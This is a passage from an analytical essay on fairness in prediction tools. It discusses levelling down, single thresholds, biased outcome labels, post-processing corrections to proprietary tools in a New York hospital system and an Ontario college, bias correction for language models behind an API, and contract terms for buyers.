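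Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires every group to reach a chosen level and offers no reward for pulling anyone down. On the income data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to the level that demographic parity had given them and left men's rate alone. Overall accuracy was higher than under parity, so the reduction for men had not been necessary to help women. (They measured this on the training data, so the size of the effect on new people is uncertain.)

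The second lender, which bought yes-or-no predictions, could require a true positive rate of at least 70%. It would then raise group *a*'s rate instead of lowering group *b*'s. This would add only seven wrong decisions, but it would double group *a*'s false positive rate from 20% to 40%, which means 100 more bad loans for 50 more good ones. The lender wouldn't have this choice under equalized odds, because group *a* can't reach group *b*'s original rates.

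Hardt and colleagues gave the best reply when they argued that the lost profit in the FICO study is an incentive to improve the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a version of this argument, and compare it with what happened in Benton County, Oregon. The county temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, intending to speed up equal treatment. Similarly, a developer could make a model worse for a company's most profitable customers until the company made it work for everyone.

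But even when a company can improve its model, as a lender with a bought-in score cannot, levelling down also harms people outside the company. Under the second lender's equalized odds correction, 50 people in group *b* who would have repaid lose their loans, and levelling down in cancer screening would lead to missed tumours. Some equalizing measures only look like levelling down. If a college has a fixed number of places, any taken from one group become available to another.

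### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, object to group-specific cutoffs on behalf of individuals. They consider a court deciding whom to detain before trial. Here Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and p is the probability of this given everything the court can observe. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. Detaining someone produces an average net benefit of

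p − c

so the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds c, whatever their race. If the court must also equalize false positive rates, the best rule generally has a different threshold for each race. It might detain white defendants above a 10% risk and black defendants above 20%. A white defendant with a 15% risk then goes to jail, while a black defendant with the same risk goes home.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unequal standards. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the cutoff was 0.5 for everyone, but the true positive rates were 90% and 75% because a larger share of group *b*'s repayers had low scores. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, so they can differ even between groups with the same average risk.

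They estimated the stakes for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, assuming that the court detains 30%.

| Rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

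The single threshold also had a drawback. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The argument assumes that p is the true risk given what the court can observe, that every violent crime and every detention counts the same, and that only immediate effects matter. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out weaknesses in all three assumptions. For example, detaining a sole carer of young children does more harm than detaining someone without children, and in lending, favouring minority applicants could produce a better distribution of wealth over time.

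The premise about true risk is the hardest to check, because calibration doesn't establish it. Suppose 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend. A malicious official uses prior arrests to score black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but scores every white defendant at 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups. With a single threshold of 30%, the court detains some black defendants and no white ones. *Redlining* was similar, in that lenders refused whole neighbourhoods and ignored information that would have identified creditworthy minority applicants. Someone who buys a score can't tell from R, A and Y whether its maker ignored information in this way.

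In Hardt and colleagues' first scenario, the score is each applicant's true probability of repaying. With a single cutoff at 82%, the lender approves an applicant from group *a* and refuses one from group *b*, although the two have identical financial records and differ only in ancestry. Anyone who finds that unfair can't consistently believe that treating equal risks equally is always enough for fairness.

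The disagreement is about whom an applicant should be compared with. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare people with the same predicted risk, while equalized odds compares people with the same eventual outcome. A refused applicant who would have repaid can reasonably care about the second comparison, but the lender must decide before knowing the outcome. The case for a single threshold is strongest when the features are ones that should count, the score uses them equally well for every group, and the outcome is reliable. Better data, or milder consequences such as supervision instead of jail, would reduce the harm from errors under either rule.

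### When people respond to the rule

All these arguments take each group's behaviour as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who know the rule and decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying taxes. Complying has a personal cost, and a favourable decision has a value r, which the paper calls the *stakes*. A person complies if

cost ≤ r × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

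Error rates therefore affect behaviour. If repaying were a choice of this kind, the second lender's equalized odds correction would weaken group *b*'s incentive to repay by a third, because it narrows the difference between the group's rates from 0.6 to 0.4.

The paper proves that an institution can always equalize error rates and the share of approved people who comply across groups, if it can set different stakes for each group. The institution first equalizes the error rates with a randomized correction, then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply equally often. Equal compliance rates remove the conflict between the two conditions.

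Getting both groups to comply at the same rate can require unequal rewards for the same decision. Suppose the costs of complying have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and average 0 in group *a* and 1 in group *b*. With a difference of 0.4 between the error rates, a favourable decision has to be worth 2.5 units more to group *b*. If it is worth nothing to group *a* and 2.5 units to group *b*, half of each group complies. Without an incentive, only 16% of group *b* would comply.

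Equal stakes can also work if the two groups' cost distributions cross at a positive cost. If group *a*'s costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead, a reward of 5 units for everyone brings compliance to 84% in both groups. But if group *b*'s average cost is −1, equal stakes work only if they penalize compliance. Compliance then falls from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups, which is levelling down again.

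The result applies only where people can still change their behaviour, so it doesn't cover criminal records or medical diagnoses. A lender could in theory vary interest rates or loan sizes by group, but offering better terms based on race or sex raises the same legal problem as separate cutoffs.

### Outcomes that are themselves biased

Equal error rates mean little if Y records the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a measure of need. But because access to care is unequal, health systems spend less on black patients than on white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients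 with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An equalized odds correction fitted to cost would not have solved this. Suppose 40 of 100 white patients and 40 of 100 black patients seriously need help. Of those in need, 36 white patients and 24 black patients go on to have high costs, and nobody else does. A perfect predictor of high cost flags exactly those 60 people.

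| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, measured against high cost | 36/36 = 100% | 24/24 = 100% |
| False positive rate, measured against high cost | 0/64 = 0% | 0/76 = 0% |
| Share of patients in need whom the tool flags | 36/40 = 90% | 24/40 = 60% |

The predictor satisfies equalized odds, so there is nothing to correct by that criterion, but it still misses 40% of the black patients who need help. Checking its calibration against cost would not reveal the problem either.

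If a seller trained a tool to predict cost, a hospital with records of illness can still use illness as Y when it fits the correction. The corrected rule then has equal error rates across groups for illness, but it keeps the tool's ranking within each group, so a patient with higher predicted costs can still rank ahead of a sicker patient in the same group.

Criminal justice has a similar problem because researchers observe arrests instead of crimes. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, black offenders are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offence. Partly for this reason, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used arrests for violent crime. They cite research in which the racial breakdown of those arrests matched what victims reported, which makes the measure more trustworthy than arrests for minor offences.

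Even when the record of outcomes is accurate, equal error rates don't show whether an earlier injustice shaped those outcomes. Kusner and Loftus give the example of employers who are less likely to hire disabled people, which makes it harder for disabled borrowers to repay loans. A lender can satisfy equal opportunity by approving the same share of repayers with and without disabilities, but that comparison leaves out people who defaulted because of discrimination. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model to estimate who would have repaid without the discrimination. That estimate depends on assumptions about how employers and borrowers would have behaved, which records of scores, groups and defaults can't confirm.

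## Correcting a proprietary tool from outside

A hospital or college that has bought a prediction tool can't wait for everyone to agree on what fairness requires. If the tool misses more people in one group than in another, the buyer has to decide what to do about it. The practical argument for a derived predictor has five premises:

1. The buyer cannot retrain the tool.
2. The buyer sees the tool's score for each person.
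3. The buyer holds the group (A) and the eventual outcome (Y) for enough past cases.
4. The buyer controls the cutoff that turns a score into a decision.
5. Moving the cutoff reduces a harm that matters.

If all five premises hold, the buyer should set a separate cutoff for each group, where the law allows it, instead of using the tool as delivered. Access to scores, records and cutoffs makes this correction possible, and the buyer can't retrain the tool, which would be the main alternative. The premise about harm gives the buyer a reason to make the correction, because narrowing a measured gap doesn't help patients who go untreated.

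Hardt and colleagues took this access for granted in the FICO study. A hospital system and a college offer more realistic tests.

### Asthma and readmission alerts in New York

NYC Health + Hospitals, the city's public hospital system, examined two models in its medical record system, one that predicts emergency visits for asthma and one that predicts unplanned readmissions. Both come from commercial software, according to HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), which describes a conference session about the project.

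The project team compared patient groups by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance to see how often each model failed to flag patients who later needed care. Equal rates of missed cases mean equal true positive rates, so the target was equal opportunity. The team tried two post-processing methods and judged threshold adjustment more effective. It significantly reduced the gaps while maintaining accuracy and alert rates. HIMSS gives no figures for these results and does not name the other method.

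A hospital with a fixed number of nurses needs to keep the number of alerts steady, but this limits what the correction can achieve. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups will be readmitted. A single cutoff produces 150 alerts in group *a*, which catch 70 of these patients, and 100 alerts in group *b*, which catch 50. The hospital raises the cutoff for group *a* and lowers it for group *b* until it catches 60 in each, with 120 alerts in one group and 130 in the other. The gap in the share of patients caught falls from 20 percentage points to zero, and the total stays at 250 alerts. But the hospital still misses 80 patients, and 10 more of them are in group *a* than before. To miss fewer patients overall, it needs a better model or enough staff to handle more alerts.

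The project shows that a public hospital system can obtain the scores, groups and outcomes it needs to fit a correction, but that the work takes some skill. The team found the documentation of existing free tools sparse and outdated, so it wrote its own code and published it with a guide for other hospitals. HIMSS does not report that the hospitals used the new cutoffs on patients, or that fewer patients went to an emergency department as a result.

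Evidence of that kind is rare. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published by November 2022. All of them used existing records, and none evaluated a correction in a real clinical setting. Although 85% reported success, researchers may be less likely to publish corrections that fail. Seven studies recalibrated a model's scores, and one used the compromise between calibration and equal error rates that Pleiss and colleagues proposed. None of the output corrections in the review used group-specific cutoffs.

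*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, another review, describes a less successful attempt. Researchers found that a model for detecting opioid misuse missed more cases in some ethnic groups than in others. They tried race-specific cutoffs and then recalibration by race, but these only partly reduced inequities in who got referred for treatment and education. The review concludes that such corrections are usually insufficient. That seems right if the standard is full equality, but a hospital that can't change the model may still prefer a partial improvement to none.

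### An early warning system at an Ontario college

Colleges buy *early warning systems* to predict which students will not complete their programmes, so advisers can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what a public college in Ontario could achieve by adjusting such a tool's outputs. The college used a platform that chose and trained the model automatically. College staff could add data but not change the algorithm.

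The researchers couldn't run their tests on the live tool, so they built a substitute of the same general type. They used the college's records of 168,550 first-semester students, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. They trained the substitute on half of the records, calibrated its scores on a quarter and measured the results on the remaining 42,138. They tested the adjustments without looking inside the substitute or retraining it. They had no data to check whether the substitute's scores resembled the live tool's, so the exact error rates may not carry over.

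In this study, "positive" means predicted success. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the tool misses, and a false negative is a student who would have succeeded but is flagged anyway, which takes up an adviser's time. "Missed" and "needlessly flagged" are clearer names for these errors.

McConvey and colleagues tested six adjustments, one attribute at a time:

- *GetFair* searches for a single cutoff for everybody that gives the best weighted sum of fairness and accuracy.
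- *Decoupled classifiers* rescale the scores separately within each group.
- *Reject option classification* reverses some predictions for students who score close to the cutoff, depending on their group.
- *Bias scores*, the method of Chen and colleagues, reverse the predictions that contribute most to a gap for their cost in accuracy.
- *Bias mitigation* trains a second model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces some of the predictions that would change most.
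- *Group-balanced thresholds* give each group its own cutoff so that about half of the group is predicted to succeed.

They dropped a seventh method because it handles only two groups and would have needed months of computing time for one comparison.

The table gives the results for residency. Each missed rate is a share of the students who would not succeed, and each needlessly flagged rate is a share of those who would.

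| Adjustment | Predictions changed | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Needlessly flagged, domestic | Needlessly flagged, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| GetFair | 942 | 49.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Bias scores | 76 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
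| Bias mitigation | 706 | 43.8% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 15,485 | 16.4% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 50.0% |

Calibration had created much of the initial gap in missed students. Before calibration, the model missed 37% of struggling domestic students and 41% of struggling international students. Calibration widened that gap from 4 points to 12.5, which McConvey and colleagues describe as a slight increase. This is another instance of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The published rates imply that about 66% of domestic students and 85% of international students succeed. Once the scores reflect that difference, a struggling international student is more likely to score above the cutoff and be missed.

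Three of the adjustments barely reduced the gap or reduced it only by missing more domestic students. GetFair uses one cutoff for everyone, so it can't treat the groups separately. Decoupled classifiers rescaled scores that were already calibrated. The bias-score method is meant for cases where the group is unknown at runtime. The college knows which students are international, but the researchers used the method to infer each student's group from the score alone, so two students with the same score always got the same prediction.

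### Corrections that helped the wrong group

Reject option classification and bias mitigation both require the disadvantaged group as an input. In this study, the code used the smallest group. For residency, that was international students, whom the tool already predicted to succeed more often (92% compared with 76%). Both methods then gave them even more predictions of success.

Reject option classification widened the gap in predicted success from 16 to 21 points. It changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students. The published rates imply that about 570 of these students would go on to struggle, and that the method removed nearly half of the international students on the advisers' lists. The result was the same with each of 20 random seeds, because the choice of group depended only on the head count.

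McConvey and colleagues then repeated both tests, treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its other settings assumed the group to correct was a minority. Reject option classification gave a much better result.

| Reject option classification | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Needlessly flagged, domestic | Needlessly flagged, international |
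|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Smallest group treated as disadvantaged | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Group with fewest predicted successes treated as disadvantaged | 49.9% | 46.2% | 5.2% | 4.3% |

In the last row, the gap in missed students falls from 12.5 to 3.7 points, and the gap in needless flags falls from 6 to 0.9 points. This is close to equalized odds, although nobody tuned the method to reach it. With two groups, the method amounts to using a separate cutoff for each group, 0.4 for domestic students and 0.6 for international students. Based on the published rates, accuracy falls by only about 0.4 percentage points.

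The correction does harm domestic students, as the paper emphasises. The tool misses about 500 more struggling domestic students, while finding about 280 more struggling international students. But it also flags about 300 fewer students in total, so the college could raise both cutoffs slightly and find some of the students it missed without giving advisers more work.

Coding a prediction of success as the favourable result was also questionable. If a flag brings help, being flagged is the favourable result for a struggling student, and the tool serves international students worse. If the researchers had coded a flag as favourable and kept the rule about group size, reject option classification would have produced exactly the better result in the last row. A buyer therefore has to decide what counts as a benefit before asking which group is worse off. McConvey and colleagues rightly add that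 neither a group's size nor its rate of predicted success can establish who is disadvantaged.

### Advisers' caseloads

The adjustments also changed how many students an adviser would have to see. In McConvey and colleagues' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, the unadjusted tool flags about 18% of students, or roughly 35 per adviser.

Group-balanced thresholds flag about half of all students, or 100 per adviser, which is too many for advisers to use the flags to decide whom to see first. The thresholds did bring the groups' rates of predicted success close together. The impossible caseload came from the researchers' choice of a 50% target, not from using separate cutoffs. With a target of 82%, the groups would have had equal rates and advisers would have had about the same number of flagged students as before.

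The bias scores had the opposite effect when the researchers applied them to gender.

| | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students needlessly flagged | 3.4% → 0.2% | 6.9% → 0.5% |
| Struggling students missed | 56% → 84% | 41% → 73% |
| All students flagged | 12% → 4% | 23% → 9% |

Each adviser would see about 12 students instead of 35, but the published rates imply that the tool would miss about 3,400 more struggling students among the 42,138. Every gap between women and men still narrowed. The gap in needless flags fell from 3.5 points to 0.3, and the gap in missed students fell from 15.5 to 10.3.

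McConvey and colleagues call it *fairness theatre* when the figures on a dashboard converge but the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. A buyer can guard against this by checking each group's error rates as well as the gaps between them, as Mittelstadt and colleagues also recommend.

A tiny group probably triggered the change. The researchers had set a limit of 5 points on the gap in true positive rates, and women and men were already within it. But a third category, which combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing, had a true positive rate of only 67%. It included 42 students in the test records, about 18 of whom succeeded. To bring this category within the limit, the method reversed 4,842 predictions, nearly all for women and men. The category's true positive rate rose to 100%, but the tool then missed two thirds of the category's struggling students,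 up from 29%. If the researchers had applied the limit only to groups with enough records, the method might have left the predictions alone, but the smallest group would have had no protection.

Most of the adjustments barely changed the age gaps. The unadjusted tool missed 43% of struggling students under 25, 62% of those aged 25 to 35 and 67% of those over 35. Group-balanced thresholds reduced these rates to between 12% and 16%, but needlessly flagged 37% to 44% of the successful students in each age group.

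McConvey and colleagues conclude that no method delivered consistent gains in equity. That holds for the six adjustments as they ran them, but none of the six chose group-specific cutoffs to equalize error rates, which is what Hardt and colleagues proposed. The repeated run of reject option classification came closest to testing that proposal, and its results were good. The study is better evidence of what can go wrong when a buyer takes a method from a published paper, fills in the missing details and checks only the gaps between groups.

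### Records, staff and help

A buyer that can't retrain a proprietary tool may still be able to replace it. McConvey and colleagues trained a working model from the college's own records. Given one student who would succeed and one who wouldn't, the model's calibrated scores rank the two correctly about 86% of the time. The college could therefore have replaced its tool in principle, but it lacks data scientists and the money to keep them, a common problem at public institutions. Correcting the tool's output is the cheaper option for such a buyer, but the buyer should still compare the cost of the correction with the cost of a simple model of its own.

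The college's records of A contained no data on race or disability, and they showed whether a student was the first in their family to attend college for only 47% of students. The college could correct for residency, age and, with difficulty, gender, but it couldn't check the groups that often matter most. The study examined each attribute separately, so it also can't show whether correcting for one attribute harms people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

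The outcome was also a poor guide to who needs help. The college counts a student as unsuccessful if they fail, run out of money, choose the wrong programme or transfer to another institution. An adviser might help with the first three, but a student who transfers may be doing well. The college had no record of which students had received support, so it couldn't use Mishler and colleagues' counterfactual correction.

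The premise about harm is the hardest to satisfy. McConvey and colleagues cite a review that found limited evidence that the help these systems trigger keeps students enrolled. If an adviser's call makes no difference, equal chances of getting one are worth little, and a student who was doing fine may feel stigmatised by it. They also cite research showing that hiring more advisers can do more good than choosing more carefully whom to call. A college could test whether the calls help by calling a random half of the students near the cutoff and comparing the two halves' outcomes. The trial would also give it better outcome data for fitting the correction.

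### Models behind an API

Some buyers get even less than a fixed score. A company that uses a commercial language model sends it text through an *application programming interface* (API) and receives text in return. The company can't see the model's weights or how the model represents a person internally. At best, it also receives *log probabilities*, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word or part of a word.

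The company can make a score from log probabilities alone. It describes an applicant, asks whether they will repay, offers the answers A for yes and B for no, and compares the probabilities of the two letters. If it knows the applicant's group, it can then fit a derived predictor in the usual way.

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, deal with the harder case in which the company doesn't know the group at runtime. Their method asks the language model to predict the group as well. For equalized odds and a prediction of whether someone earns more than $50,000, it works like this:

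1. Ask for the probability that the person earns more than $50,000. Suppose the answer is 0.6.
2. Ask which group the person belongs to, first supposing that they earn more than $50,000 and then supposing that they don't. Suppose the probability of group *a* is 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.
3. Multiply to get four probabilities: 0.42 for a high earner in group *a*, 0.18 for a high earner in group *b*, and 0.2 for a low earner in each group.
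4. Adjust these probabilities to fit a sample of people whose real incomes and groups are known, because a language model's raw probabilities can be far off and can change with the wording of the question.
5. Fit a fairness method to the adjusted probabilities, such as the LinearPost method of Xian and Zhao.

The result, like a bias-score rule, is not a derived predictor. It doesn't remove the legal problem either, because a lender that infers an applicant's race with a model is still using race in its decision.

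Xian and colleagues tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, covering incomes, reoffending, occupations and offensive online comments. For both GPT-4o and the open models, it generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the uncorrected predictions. More capable models tended to do better, which is encouraging because GPT-4o is now an old model.

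Asking about the group usually helped, but it was of little use on COMPAS, where the answers identified a defendant's race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%. It was also largely unnecessary on short biographies, because the model's probabilities for 28 occupations already predicted a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%.

The method is most useful to buyers with few labelled records. On one income dataset, Xian and colleagues varied the number of labelled records from 100 to 20,000, using open models so that they could also train on the models' internal representations. With fewer than 1,000 records, correcting the language model's predictions gave the best results. With more, training a fair model directly on the income data did better than correction, and with many more, training on the internal representations did too. A company with several thousand labelled records should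 therefore probably try training its own model before it pays for an API.

The correction needs the model's probabilities, which an API may return only in part or not at all. When Xian and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely options, so some of the 28 occupations were missing and the researchers had to fill in a very low value for them. If an API returns no probabilities, a buyer can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. Counting is expensive because a precise estimate takes many queries. Even with 100 repeats, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which can easily put someone on the wrong side of a cutoff.

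A buyer might also tell the model to "assign labels equally across groups". Xian and colleagues note that such instructions work inconsistently, and if one fails, the buyer can only guess at a better wording. Fitting a correction to labelled records at least lets the buyer measure the gap between groups and adjust it.

### What to secure in the contract

Most of the premises depend on what the seller agrees to provide, so they are best secured before the contract is signed. According to McConvey and colleagues, vendors' contracts generally forbid buyers from inspecting or changing the model. A buyer that accepts these terms should ask for four things in return.

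The buyer should ask for every person's raw, unrounded score and the version of the model that produced it. A list of flagged students or a colour code is not enough. The seller should also state which outcome the score predicts. For an API, the contract should guarantee access to probabilities.

Next, the buyer needs notice of updates. Narla describes a credit model that passes a fairness check at launch and is then retrained six months later. Its accuracy stays the same, so the lender's dashboard looks normal while the gap between groups widens. Notice alone may not be enough, because the seller may update the score again before the lender learns who defaulted. The contract can require the seller to score past applicants with the new version, using the information available when they applied, so that the lender can match the new scores with outcomes it already has. The lender should also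 be able to keep the old version running until it has fitted and tested the new cutoffs.

Automatic monitoring helps between updates. Narla points to Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates measures of bias at regular intervals and raises an alert when one leaves an allowed range. A buyer can run similar checks itself if it has the scores.

The third term is outcome data. A hospital may not know that its patient was readmitted somewhere else, and a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. A seller with many customers may be able to fill some of these gaps with totals by score, group and outcome instead of individual records. The buyer should check that those totals come from a population like its own, since borrowers at another bank may behave differently.

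Finally, the buyer needs the right to set the cutoffs, including a separate one for each group where that is lawful, and software that supports this. If the tool sends alerts directly to nurses using one built-in cutoff, the buyer cannot apply even a perfectly fitted correction. The contract should also allow the buyer to test the tool and publish the results, so that other buyers can learn from them.

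McConvey and colleagues go further, recommending contracts that set limits on disparities, disclose who was in the training data and which features the developers chose, require regular audits, and provide remedies when a gap exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that many institutions can't judge a vendor's claims about fairness, that a few large firms dominate the market for educational technology, and that audit rights often achieve little because the systems are complex and vendors don't cooperate.

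These obstacles are a good reason to prioritize specific deliveries over a general right to audit. Even a college with no data scientists can tell whether it has received last month's scores. Bargaining power is harder to get, but buyers could negotiate together. Ontario alone has 24 public colleges, and many of them probably want the same terms.

Buyers should also press for the right to have the model retrained, which is on McConvey and colleagues' list, because cutoffs can't change the tool's ranking within a group. If the tool ranks a struggling international student as less at risk than hundreds of other international students who are doing well, advisers can reach that student only by calling all of the others too.
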